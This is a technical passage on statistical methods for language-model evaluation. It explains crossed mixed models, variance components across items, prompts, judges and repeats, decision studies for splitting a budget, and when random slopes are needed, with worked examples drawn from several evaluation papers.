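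For the multilingual models the random part was `(1 | architecture)`, since there was only one model of each architecture.

The multilingual models averaged 0.202 in English and 0.170 in Spanish, a difference of 0.032 (p = 0.011). Each average had a standard error of 0.021, but the standard error of the difference was only 0.011, because the same three models were scored in both languages and their general ability cancels out. The single-language models averaged 0.249 in English and 0.245 in Spanish. The standard error of that difference was 0.020, because the scores come from different models and their general ability does not cancel out. This is exactly the standard error that two unrelated groups would give, which suggests that the fit assigned no variance to architecture and was therefore singular.

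The multilingual result comes from only three models, which provide little evidence about multilingual models in general. Its p-value uses 22 degrees of freedom, which is 36 scores minus 12 for the fixed effects and two for the differences between the models. The formula assumes that the language gap is the same in every model, just as the formula in the developer study assumed that feelings were linked to productivity in the same way for everyone. A repeated-measures analysis of variance on the same data, which judges the gap by how much it varies across the three models, had two degrees of freedom and gave p = 0.045, still below the usual threshold.

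The gap also depends heavily on the task. The fitted coefficients imply that English was ahead by about 0.11 at detecting sexism and by 0.03 or 0.04 at naming its type, while Spanish was ahead by about 0.05 at classifying intention. When the researchers refitted the model without interactions, the average difference stayed at 0.032, but its standard error nearly doubled and p rose to 0.16. The significant result is therefore an average over these three tasks, whose gaps differ too much to support a claim about other tasks. Each score summarizes a whole test set, so the formula has no term for individual tweets. Each score also comes from only one trained model, so the residual includes any chance variation in training.

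## The crossed model and the standard error it gives

Most evaluations record a score for every answer, so an analyst can model items and wordings directly instead of working with one summary score per test set. Suppose a single language model answers N items, each in V prompt variants, with R repeats of every combination. If the same V templates serve all the items, items and prompts are crossed, and the model is

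y_ipr = μ + a_i + b_p + c_ip + e_ipr

Here y_ipr is the score on repeat r of item i in wording p, and μ is the language model's mean score over all the items and wordings the evaluator might have used. An easy item has a positive a_i, and a wording that raises scores on average has a positive b_p. The interaction c_ip is the amount by which a combination of item and wording scores above or below what their separate effects would predict. For example, an instruction to answer with a single letter might cause trouble only on a question about the alphabet. The residual e_ipr accounts for differences between repeats of the same item and wording.

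Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fits this model in lme4 with

`score ~ (1 | item) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | item:prompt)`

The only fixed effect is the intercept, μ. When every cell has the same number of scores, the estimate of μ is the average score, so the reason to fit a mixed model is to get the standard error.

The prompt effect b_p exists only because the items share the same wordings. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave each request its own paraphrases by translating it through several languages and back into English. Their wordings are nested in requests, so they report a single share of variance for phrasing, which combines the variances of b_p and c_ip.

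### How the layout separates the variances

The scores form a table with a row for each item, a column for each wording and R scores in each cell. Differences between the row averages reflect the items, and differences between the column averages reflect the wordings. A cell's average may differ from what its row and column averages predict because of the interaction between item and wording or because of noise. Scores within a cell differ only because of noise.

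Analysis of variance turns this into equations. For each source, it computes a mean square, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. The mean squares are scaled so that all four would be about equal if repeat noise were the only source of variation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, works through the method for language models crossed with items. Messing lists the expected mean squares for items crossed with prompts. In the table, each source's name stands for its variance component. The example has 200 items, five prompt wordings and five repeats, with components of 0.12 for items, 0.0009 for prompts, 0.03 for item-by-prompt and 0.06 for the residual.

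| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | N − 1 | residual + R × item-by-prompt + VR × item | 3.21 |
| Prompt | V − 1 | residual + R × item-by-prompt + NR × prompt | 1.11 |
| Item-by-prompt | (N − 1)(V − 1) | residual + R × item-by-prompt | 0.21 |
| Residual | NV(R − 1) | residual | 0.06 |

An analyst could calculate the variance components from these four mean squares. The interaction component is (0.21 − 0.06)/5 = 0.03, the prompt component is (1.11 − 0.21)/1,000 = 0.0009, and the item component is (3.21 − 0.21)/25 = 0.12. With balanced data, REML gives the same estimates unless one of them would be negative. The prompt component is estimated with only four degrees of freedom, so estimates of it from real data vary a great deal.

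The last row of the table disappears when R is 1. If the language model answers an item correctly five times out of five in one wording and never in another, the item and the wording clearly interact. If it answers another item correctly three times in one wording and twice in the other, luck could explain the difference. With a single call per cell, both items could produce one right answer and one wrong one, and no calculation could tell them apart. The item-by-prompt mean square then estimates 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, and lme4 stops with an error if the formula asks for an interaction with as many levels as there are scores. In Stanford AIMS Lab's simulation of models and items, the estimated interaction is likewise badly inflated with one trial per cell and approaches its true value only as the trials accumulate.

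This hardly matters if an evaluator plans to use one repeat per cell in future, since they then need only the total of 0.09. To judge whether extra repeats would help, they need separate figures for the noise and the interaction, because repeats average out only the noise.

Each repeat must also be a new call to the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected three scores from each judge for each answer, but 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an identical stored reply. The residual variance was zero until Anand dealt with the cache.

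Even genuine repeats of one wording give no information about other wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated judge whose score depends entirely on how the scoring instruction is phrased. Repeating one phrasing gives a perfect reliability of 1.000. Using three phrasings recovers the variance between phrasings on average, but three are too few for a precise estimate.

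### The variance of the mean score

Averaging all NVR scores gives μ plus four averages, one for each random term. The item effects appear in every score, but there are only N different ones, so their average has variance item/N. The V prompt effects contribute prompt/V. There are NV interaction effects, one per cell, and NVR residuals. Since the model assumes that the four kinds of effect are independent, their variances add:

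variance of the mean = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(NV) + residual/(NVR)

Each variance component is divided by the number of separate draws from it in the design, so only the residual is divided by the total number of scores.

The table extends the earlier example of a model that answers 70% of 200 items correctly, with a variance of 0.15 between items and 0.06 between repeats. With only one wording, the 0.15 includes both the items' general difficulty and the wording's effect on each item. The table splits it into 0.12 for general difficulty and 0.03 for the item-specific effect of wording. It also adds a prompt variance of 0.0009, so wordings shift the overall score with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

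Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 calls, using 200 items, one wording and five repeats. The variance of the mean is

0.12/200 + 0.0009/1 + 0.03/200 + 0.06/1,000 = 0.00171

and the standard error is 0.041. An analyst who treats the 1,000 scores as independent divides the total variance of 0.2109 by 1,000 and gets a standard error of 0.015. With a score of 70%, the 95% interval should run from about 62% to 78%, but this analyst reports 67% to 73%. Such intervals would contain the true mean only about half the time.

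Using the same 1,000 calls for five wordings and one repeat gives

0.12/200 + 0.0009/5 + 0.03/1,000 + 0.06/1,000 = 0.00087

and a standard error of 0.029. The residual term is the same as before, because the number of calls is the same. The improvement comes from the prompt term, which falls by a factor of five, and to a lesser extent from the interaction.

| Items | Prompts | Repeats | Calls | Standard error | Share of variance from the prompt term |
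|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.044 | 46% |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 53% |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.041 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 | 81% |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 21% |
| 333 | 3 | 1 | 999 | 0.027 | 40% |

More repeats do not reduce the prompt term, because R does not appear in it. With one wording and 200 items, the standard error would still be 0.041 even with infinitely many repeats. More items would lower it, but with one wording it cannot fall below √0.0009, or 0.03.

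An interval that leaves out the prompt term therefore narrows around the score for one wording as the benchmark grows, and becomes less likely to contain the mean over wordings. In this example, with one repeat, coverage (the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true value) would be about 85% with 200 items and 47% with 2,000. Messing found the same pattern in 4,676 human-judged comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When one judge with one wording replaced the human voters, the usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000.

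Some analyses don't need the prompt term. Suppose the analyst averages each item's five repeats and computes a standard error from the spread of the 200 averages. The result, 0.028, is correct for a claim about new items in the same wording, which may be what a company wants if its product will always use that wording. lme4 will also produce this figure when there is only one prompt, because a factor with a single level cannot have a random intercept and the analyst has to drop the term. The mixed model then fits without trouble, but its standard error does not account for how the language model's performance on such tasks varies with the wording.

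An evaluator can also reduce the prompt term by drawing a new wording for every item instead of using one template throughout. The effects of individual wordings then average out over the items. With 200 items, one wording per item and five repeats, the variance is (0.12 + 0.0009 + 0.03)/200 + 0.06/1,000, and the standard error is 0.029, about the same as with five shared templates. However, the evaluator can no longer estimate how much wordings matter in general, since no two items share one. This approach also requires a large supply of equally reasonable wordings.

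### Adding judges and models

When language-model judges score the answers, the choice of judge adds terms in the same way. With one temperature setting, the model becomes

score = mean + item + prompt + judge + item-by-prompt + item-by-judge + prompt-by-judge + residual

Here an item is a question and the answer being judged, and a prompt is one wording of the judge's instructions. The judge effect reflects how lenient a judge is overall. The item-by-judge effect reflects disagreement between judges about particular answers, which can be large even when the judges give the same average score.

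Messing uses one formula for judges and for the language models under test:

`score ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | item:prompt) + (1 | item:model) + (1 | prompt:model)`

The `model` factor is a fixed effect whose levels are the judges in one analysis and the tested models in another. If a study varies the temperature, Messing adds it as another fixed effect, with random interactions between temperature and items and between temperature and prompts. Temperatures of 0 and 1 are chosen deliberately and produce different behaviour, so they would be poorly modelled as random draws from a population.

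With M judges, the variance of the mean follows the rule about separate draws:

item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(NV) + item-by-judge/(NM) + prompt-by-judge/(VM) + residual/(NVMR)

This applies to the average over those particular judges. A claim about judges in general needs an extra judge/M term, which sets another minimum for the standard error that adding items or repeats cannot reduce. Messing's intervals for Chatbot Arena include this term.

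If M refers to the tested models instead, an average over all of them is rarely interesting. For the score of one model, M is 1, so the item-by-model variance is added to the item variance and the prompt-by-model variance to the prompt variance. Wording can therefore still matter for a single model even if the prompt component is small in a study of many models, because each model may score better with different wordings and these differences cancel in the average. In a comparison between two models, the shared effects of items and prompts cancel, but their interactions with the model remain.

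The formula leaves out three-way interactions, such as a judge who misreads one answer under one wording. These interactions go into the residual, which the calculation divides by R even though repeats cannot reduce the interactions. Messing's simulations suggest that this has little effect on how accurately designs are ranked. With a three-way component as large as the largest two-way one, the agreement between the predicted and true rankings fell only from 0.895 to 0.877, where 1 is perfect agreement.

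A more serious omission, which Messing acknowledges, is any interaction between the tested model and the judge. Some judges may favour some models' answers. This interaction is the term that matters most in Anand's analysis, which scored 42 systems (14 language models in three prompt configurations) with nine judges to test how reliably average scores distinguish the systems. The error includes the system-by-judge variance divided by the number of judges, and adding items does not reduce this term. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored by a language model, two judges with 30 items reached the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge with 77 items. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. This limit applies when judges grade each answer separately. When they chose between two answers instead, the system-by-judge variance almost vanished.

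### The decision study

A decision study, or D-study, predicts the standard error of a design that nobody has run yet. The evaluator fits the model to a pilot, then puts the estimated variance components and other values of N, V, R and M into the formula. The table of designs for 1,000 calls is a small example.

The calculation comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Older test theory divided a score into a true value and a single error. Cronbach and colleagues divided the error among its sources, such as the rater, the task or the occasion, which they called facets. A generalizability study estimates the variance from each facet, and a decision study uses those estimates to plan a better test. An examination board might learn, for example, that two essays with one marker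 each are more dependable than one essay with two markers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the theory in its original setting, with human and language-model raters marking a Chinese language examination. The formula for the mean of a benchmark uses the same algebra, with prompts in place of markers or occasions.

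A fixed number of calls makes the choice fairly simple. If NVR must equal B, the residual term is residual/B however the evaluator divides the calls. Extra repeats leave that term unchanged and take calls away from items and prompts, so R should be 1 whenever another suitable item or wording is available. With R at 1, the item-by-prompt term is also fixed, and the best number of wordings is

V = √(B × prompt/item)

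For 1,000 calls and the example's variances, this is 2.7, so the best design uses three wordings and 333 items. If only 200 items exist, the remaining calls should go to more wordings. The formula treats all calls as equally expensive and items and wordings as free, but a good new test question can cost far more than a call. Repeats are still necessary in the pilot, to separate noise from interaction, and when an evaluator wants to measure a model's consistency as well as its average.

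Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls. To test such a pilot, Messing took 30 items and three wordings from a larger set of judgements about political ideology and used them to predict the variance for the full design of 150 items, five wordings and eight repeats. The prediction was within 5.8% when judges compared pairs of answers. It was 25.5% too low when judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, because some small variance components were estimated as exactly zero in the pilot. The pilot still ranked the main sources of variance correctly. The test was lenient because the pilot data were part of the full data.

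Pilots on a different language model are much less reliable. In Messing's simulations, variance components from a low-noise model predicted a noisier model's variance with an error of 55–59%, and the error in the opposite direction was 127–154%. The recommended first change to the design was wrong in only 9–13% of cases, so such a pilot may be good enough to choose between adding items and adding prompts, but not to compute a confidence interval.

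Decision studies also show where further spending stops being useful. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing started from 141 items with one wording, one judge and no repeats. Using three wordings and three judges cut the predicted standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Splitting a budget on MMLU

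Messing tested the approach on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The April 2026 version of the paper used 200 questions, five wordings, three temperatures, three language models and eight repeats, a total of 72,000 calls. Messing then drew 1,000 simulated evaluations from these answers at each budget and compared three ways of dividing the calls:

- The naive split used one wording and three repeats per question.
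- The standard split used one wording and one repeat, which covers as many questions as possible.
- The guided split chose the numbers of questions, wordings and repeats with a decision study.

The guided split had roughly half the root mean squared error of standard single-prompt evaluation. The naive and standard splits stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions, because further calls could not reduce the error from relying on one wording. The guided split used those calls to test more wordings and kept improving. This agrees with the formula, in which averaging over four wordings halves the error when only the prompt term remains.

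The guided split's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time at every budget, so they were somewhat too wide for this target. The naive intervals contained it 91–93% of the time. Messing gives no separate coverage figure for the standard split. The simulations apparently measured error against accuracy on the same pool of 200 questions, while the intervals also allowed for new questions. That would help explain the guided intervals' extra width. It would also help explain why the naive intervals came so close to 95% coverage even though they ignored variation between wordings, since the unnecessary allowance for new questions partly made up for that omission.

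A later version of the paper gives a reason to be cautious about the size of the improvement. One of the five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before they reached one. Messing now excludes that wording and uses the other four. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the mean's variance to 70%. The April comparison also used five wordings, presumably including the faulty one, which would make any single-prompt design look worse. The general result would hold without that wording, because the standard split cannot average over wordings, but the factor of two might not. The prompt component also depends heavily on which wordings count as reasonable. Four sound templates and one broken one are not exchangeable, and a normal distribution describes them badly.

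### The earlier use in machine learning

Messing's work builds on statistical methods that machine-learning researchers had already begun to use. Information-retrieval researchers had used analysis of variance to study the components of search engines. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, went further by combining mixed models, a significance test and a reliability coefficient to analyze the scores of trained models. They wanted to know whether a new training method beats an old one across a range of settings, not only when the best run of each is compared.

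Their test is the likelihood ratio test that Graziotin and colleagues applied to developers' productivity. It compares two mixed models of the scores. Both include a random intercept for each test input, such as a text to summarise, but only one includes a fixed difference between the systems. Analysts can add features of the text, such as its readability, to see whether the difference depends on them.

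The reliability coefficient is

variance between test inputs / (variance between test inputs + all other variance)

Hagmann and colleagues cite a convention that calls values of the coefficient below 50% poor and those from 50% to 75% moderate. The coefficient treats the texts as the things being measured, so a high value means that some texts consistently score higher than others whatever the training settings. It does not mean that the benchmark can distinguish two systems. If all the texts were equally difficult, the coefficient would be zero, even if the systems' averages were very precise. Some later work also treats the items as the things being measured. Anand makes the same objection to it and uses the variance between systems instead.

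The main example is BART+R3F, a method for adapting the language model BART to tasks such as summarising news. It adds a penalty when small random changes to the input alter the output, which should make training more stable. Its developers had reported a Rouge-1 score of 44.38 on a collection of news articles, against 44.16 for ordinary BART. Rouge-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, Rouge-2 does the same for pairs of words, and Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come in between.

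Hagmann and colleagues retrained both systems. When they compared the best run of each, BART+R3F scored higher on Rouge-1, 44.72 to 44.15 (p < 0.0001), although the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They then included all 30 versions of BART+R3F, from three penalty strengths, two types of random change and five training seeds. Ordinary BART scored higher in this comparison, 44.15 to 41.06 (again p < 0.0001), and also on the other two measures.

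Of the training settings, penalty strength caused the most variation in scores. For Rouge-1, it accounted for 15.0% of the variance, compared with 0.7% for the seed, 0.3% for the type of random change and 55.8% for differences between texts. The share due to texts is the reliability coefficient, which was 62.7% for Rouge-2 and 47.9% for Rouge-L. The strongest penalty did worse than the others, particularly on texts with rare words. For a second dataset, of Reddit posts, the original split into training and test data was unavailable. With a different split, BART+R3F's best run was significantly better only on Rouge-2, and the large gains its developers had reported did not reappear.

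The p-value for the reversal is less convincing than it looks. The test has a random intercept for the text but no term for the penalty strength, so after accounting for the text, it treats thousands of scores from the same setting as independent. Ignoring the prompt term is the same kind of mistake. The estimated variance for penalty strength, 0.00254 on a scale from 0 to 1, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.0 Rouge points. If the three strengths were a random sample, their average would have a standard error of at least 5.0/√3, or 2.9 points, and the 3.1-point deficit would be only about one standard error.

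However, BART+R3F's developers had listed the three strengths as the values to try, so they were not really a sample, and a fixed effect suits them better. The comparison then concerns the average over all three values, including one that worked badly and that a user would normally avoid by tuning the strength. The experiment gives good evidence that BART+R3F needs careful tuning, which is a weakness in a method meant to make training more stable, but it does not show that a well-tuned version is worse than ordinary BART.

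## Which random slopes an evaluation needs

The crossed model for a single language model has only random intercepts. An evaluation that estimates the effect of a predictor may also need random slopes. In the software-engineering studies, the predictor was time or the development technique. The rough equivalents in an evaluation are the repeat number, the language model, and the language model's version or release date.

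### Slopes over repeats

Graziotin and colleagues gave each developer a slope over time because people tire, learn and change mood over 90 minutes of work. The matching term in an evaluation is `(0 + repeat | item)`, which lets each item's scores trend up or down across repeats. With independent calls, there is no such trend to estimate because practice and fatigue don't carry over from one call to the next.

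If an analyst includes the term anyway, the software will estimate its variance as exactly zero in roughly half of all datasets and as a small positive number in the rest. A singular fit is therefore expected, whereas the developers' productivity could really have drifted.

In some evaluations, the order of attempts matters. An agent that keeps notes between attempts may learn from a failure or reuse a wrong conclusion, which is a form of carryover. The terms `attempt + (attempt | task)` estimate the average change per attempt and how much that change varies between tasks. Learning is often fast at first, then slows, so with only a few attempts, a separate fixed effect for each attempt may fit better than a straight line. An evaluator who wants independent repeats has to clear the agent's memory before every attempt.

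Order also matters when an evaluator asks several questions in one conversation. The terms `position + (position | session)` let performance decline at different rates in different conversations. The evaluator has to vary the order of the questions, because if question 7 always comes seventh, its difficulty can't be separated from the effect of its position.

The service can also change during data collection. In *The Dice Roll Method*, which sets out a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, Żatuchin (2026) points out that providers can alter batching, safety layers or routing without changing the version name. Żatuchin proposes comparing scores from separate time windows with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This can detect changes of any shape, but it doesn't match up items that may appear in both windows,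 so it will miss some shifts that a paired comparison would find. The test's input also needs checking, because Żatuchin had to correct the first version of the paper, in which the drift test used a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer.

A random slope over time is a poor description of drift caused by software updates, because an update usually shifts scores suddenly on one date. A fixed effect for before versus after suits a known update, and a random intercept for each run suits unknown ones.

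### How the difference between two models varies by item

In a comparison of models, by contrast, the slope is essential. Suppose models A and B answer the same N items R times each, in one wording. Score r of model m on item i is

y_imr = μ_m + a_i + d_im + e_imr

Here μ_m is the model's mean, a_i is the general easiness of the item, and e_imr is repeat noise. The interaction d_im is the amount by which the model does better or worse on this item than the other terms predict. One model may be strong in chemistry and the other in physics, for example. Averaging over repeats and subtracting B's score from A's gives the difference on item i:

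D_i = (μ_A − μ_B) + (d_iA − d_iB) + (ē_iA − ē_iB)

where ē is the average noise over the R repeats. The easiness a_i has cancelled, because it raised both scores equally. The interactions have not cancelled, since each model has its own. Averaging over the items gives

variance of the difference = 2 × item-by-model/N + 2 × residual/(NR)

With 200 items, 10 repeats, an item-by-model variance of 0.04 and a residual variance of 0.06, this is

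2 × 0.04/200 + 2 × 0.06/2,000 = 0.00040 + 0.00006 = 0.00046

and the standard error is 0.021. If each model had answered its own sample of 200 items, the item variance would not cancel. Taking that variance to be 0.11, the total would be 2 × (0.11 + 0.04)/200 + 0.00006 = 0.00156, and the standard error would be 0.039. Using the same items for both models is therefore worth as much as having more than three times as many items.

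Now suppose the analyst fits only item intercepts:

`score ~ model + (1 | item)`

This formula has no term for d_im, so the interaction goes into the residual. The item-by-model mean square is 0.06 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.46, with 199 degrees of freedom, and the mean square for repeats is 0.06, with 3,600. The fit pools them:

(199 × 0.46 + 3,600 × 0.06)/3,799 = 0.081

The reported standard error is √(2 × 0.081/2,000), or 0.009. Replacing 0.081 with 0.46 gives the correct value, 0.021. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, make the same point about experiments on people, where a treatment effect should be tested against the treatment-by-subject mean square because people differ in how they respond to the treatment. Barr, Levy and colleagues add that a test with more denominator degrees of freedom than subjects is a warning sign. The faulty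 test here has 3,799 degrees of freedom from 200 items.

The error gets worse as the evaluator adds repeats. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two equally good models.

| Repeats | Standard error, item intercepts only | Correct standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 78% |

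The simple formula is correct with one repeat, because the residual then contains the interaction in the right proportion. When there are more repeats, it counts each additional answer to the same item as independent evidence about which model is better on new items.

A standard error of 0.009 is nearly right for benchmark accuracy. If we only care about these 200 items, the interactions are fixed and only the noise varies, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.06/2,000), or about 0.008.

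In lme4, either of two formulas gives the correct result:

- `score ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | item:model)`
- `score ~ model + (model | item)`

The second formula has an explicit random slope, the difference between the two models' deviations on an item, with a variance of 2 × 0.04, or 0.08. It also lets one model's scores vary more between items than the other's. With ten models, however, `(model | item)` has ten variances and 45 correlations to estimate, while the first formula has only two variances however many models there are. The first formula assumes that all the models deviate by similar amounts and that no two are more alike than any others.

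Wordings need the same treatment as items if the claim extends beyond one wording. With a single wording, a prompt-by-model variance of 0.0005 would add 0.001 to the variance of the difference, more than twice what items and noise add combined.

### Model versions and release dates

Versions do have an order, unlike repeats, and the order is usually what interests the evaluator. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tested six versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items in nine tests of vocabulary, working memory and reasoning. They used a logistic mixed model, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer. In lme4 notation it is

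`correct ~ version + (1 | test) + (1 | item)`

Version is a fixed effect here, and each coefficient compares one version with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Flash is the lighter model in each generation and Pro the more capable one. The coefficients form a pattern when arranged by generation:

| Generation | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 (reference) | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 1.69 | 2.32 |
| 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 3.47 | 3.95 |

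Each new generation adds between 1.6 and 1.8 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the odds by between five and six. Pro is ahead of Flash by about 0.5 in each generation, and the last version has 51.92 times the odds of the first. The standard errors run from 0.22 to 0.34, so some of this regularity may be chance, but two fixed effects, for generation and tier, would describe the six versions well.

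A random intercept for version would ignore the pattern. The six values average about 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the fitted model would give the next release an even chance of falling below 2.0, and therefore of doing worse than 2.5 Pro. Nobody following these releases would expect that. Developers build each version to improve on the last and reuse much of its data and methods, so versions are neither exchangeable nor independent draws. Six versions would also give only a very rough estimate of the variance between versions.

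With more versions, evaluators can fit a trend over release dates, which takes fewer coefficients than estimating each version separately. A straight line through the six Gemini values rises by about 0.8 per release, although it misses the alternation between small and large steps. Evaluators can also let the trend vary across units. For example, `date + (date | item)` allows some items to become easier faster than others, as might happen if their answers leaked into training data.

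The Gemini analysis has no such slope, so it assumes that a new version raises the log-odds equally on every test, which is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Between the first and last versions, accuracy on algebra problems presented as images rose from 30.8% to 97.4%, which multiplies the raw odds by about 85. On finding the missing part of a picture, it rose from 53.1% to 79.6%, a factor of 3.4. This unevenness is Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' main finding, but their support for it comes from the separate accuracy figures, and the mixed model describes only an average gain. The model's standard errors leave out how much the gain varies between tests, so they are too small for a claim about cognitive tests in general. The overall improvement is large enough that it would remain after the standard errors were corrected.

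The nine tests are named and each is of interest, so a fixed-effect interaction, `version * test`, would suit them. A random slope for every version, `(version | test)`, would require estimating six variances and 15 correlations from nine tests. A random slope over numerical release order, `(order | test)`, requires only three parameters.

### The dispute over maximal models

Psycholinguists have argued for more than a decade about how many slopes to include. Barr and colleagues base the choice on the experiment's design. A unit gets a random slope for a predictor if the predictor varies within the unit and each combination of unit and condition has more than one observation. An item's subject area cannot vary within the item, so subject area gets no item slope. They recommend the maximal model, which has every slope the design allows, for testing hypotheses fixed in advance.

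Their evidence comes from simulated experiments. *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, a later methods paper, summarises the eight conditions, which varied the number of items, whether each item appeared under both treatments, and whether the treatment had any effect. When people or items really differed in their response to the treatment, models with only random intercepts produced far too many false positives. Maximal models kept the false-positive rate under control and lost little power (the chance of detecting a real effect), even when the simulated data contained no slope variation. Choosing slopes by their fit to the data gave little or no advantage in power.

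Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, object that many datasets cannot support a maximal model. They argue that when a fit fails to converge, the model is usually too complex for the data, and that even a fit that converges may be uninterpretable. They favour removing terms that the data do not support.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, measured the cost of the extra terms. In their simulations, 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds and a noise standard deviation of 300. When the effect did not vary between people or items, the results over 10,000 simulations were:

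| Model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| Random intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

The maximal model lost a fifth of the power because it was more cautious than the 5% level requires. Matuschek and colleagues then let the effect vary, with a standard deviation of up to 120 milliseconds between people and the same between items. They started from the maximal model and removed terms using likelihood ratio tests with a threshold of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05, which made doubtful terms more likely to stay. The selected model had more power than the maximal one up to a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds. Its false-positive rate was somewhat above 5%, though not much higher than the maximal model's own worst rate. With 30 people and 10 items, the advantage lasted up to about 90 milliseconds. These results exclude every sample in which any of the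 fits failed to converge, so they do not cover the cases that cause analysts the most trouble.

The two sides disagree less about evaluations than this suggests. In the simulation, noise contributes 2 × 300²/1,000, or 180, to the squared standard error of the effect. Slopes with a standard deviation of 40 contribute 40²/50 + 40²/20, or 112, 38% of the total. At a standard deviation of 120 they contribute 85%, and the selection procedure chose the maximal model almost every time. In the example of two language models with ten repeats, the item-by-model variance contributes 0.00040 of 0.00046, or 87%. With 200 items, that variance would be easy to detect, and either rule would keep the slope.

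The choice is harder when the slope is moderate and the units are few. *Linear mixed models*, a chapter from a textbook for linguists, has an example with 756 ratings of rhymes by 31 people. Adding a slope for each person raises the standard error of the main effect from 0.67 to 0.78. The chapter calls the variation between people significant, but the REML criterion falls by only 1.3 (lower is better). A likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so Matuschek and colleagues' procedure would drop the slope even at its lenient threshold, while Barr and colleagues would keep it. The main effect is significant with or without the slope. The chapter advises considering slopes for every effect that the research question depends on, and worrying less about control variables.

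### Slopes across a handful of language models

Evaluators usually have many items but few language models, so slopes that vary by language model are the most likely to fail. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked whether four language models use the same internal mechanisms for grammar in different languages. They found a direction in a model's activations that controlled a grammatical feature in one language, such as whether a verb was singular or plural, and then measured how well changing it controlled the same feature in another language. They wanted to know whether this transfer is weaker between languages with less similar grammar.

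They began with a maximal model, citing Barr and colleagues, and removed collinear slopes until the software converged. Only intercepts were left:

`max_odds ~ typological_distance * model_size + (1 | train_lang) + (1 | eval_lang) + (1 | model)`

The procedure therefore produced the kind of model that Barr and colleagues warn against most strongly. They advise trying other simplifications before dropping a slope for an effect of interest, such as removing the correlations between slopes and intercepts.

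The missing slopes affect some results more than others. Greater distance between languages went with weaker transfer at all nine sentence positions tested, with coefficients from −0.32 to −1.04, so this result would probably hold with wider intervals. The interaction between distance and model size is much more doubtful. It was significant at three positions, and Boguraev and colleagues cautiously interpret it as a stronger effect of distance in larger models. But size varies only between models, so the evidence consists of four slopes, one per model. Without a term for how those slopes vary, the test treats hundreds of language pairs as evidence about size. With four models, it would be simpler to make the model a fixed effect and report a separate distance effect for each one.

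Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, chose their slope in advance on substantive grounds. They tested seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, to find out why models do worse in some languages. One candidate was tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens into which a model splits a word. Earlier research had found that different tokenizers penalise different languages, so they included

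`(0 + fertility_z | model)`

where fertility_z is fertility in standard deviations from its mean. On reasoning tasks, the average effect of fertility was indistinguishable from zero, but the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.058, or about six percentage points, and accounted for 12.1% of the variance in scores. On tests of understanding they accounted for 1.4%. A model with only the average effect would have suggested that fertility doesn't matter, when it appears to hurt some models much more than others.

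Uppadhyay and colleagues say they left out the other slopes because those predictors describe only the language, and because adding the slopes did not improve predictions for held-out languages. The first reason is not true of their strongest predictor, the similarity between a model's internal representations of a language and of English. This similarity differs between models, and its effect could too. The estimated effect on reasoning is 0.094 per standard deviation, with a 90% interval from 0.074 to 0.116. If the effect varied between models as much as the effect of fertility does, the average over seven models would have an additional standard error of 0.058/√7, or 0.022. The interval would still be above zero but about twice as wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.14.

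The study also estimates how much the model effect varies between benchmarks. On reasoning tasks, the benchmark-by-model interaction had a standard deviation of 0.119, about twice that of the models' overall effects. If six reasoning benchmarks are treated as a sample of multilingual reasoning tasks in general, this variation alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of √(2 × 0.119²/6), or about seven percentage points.

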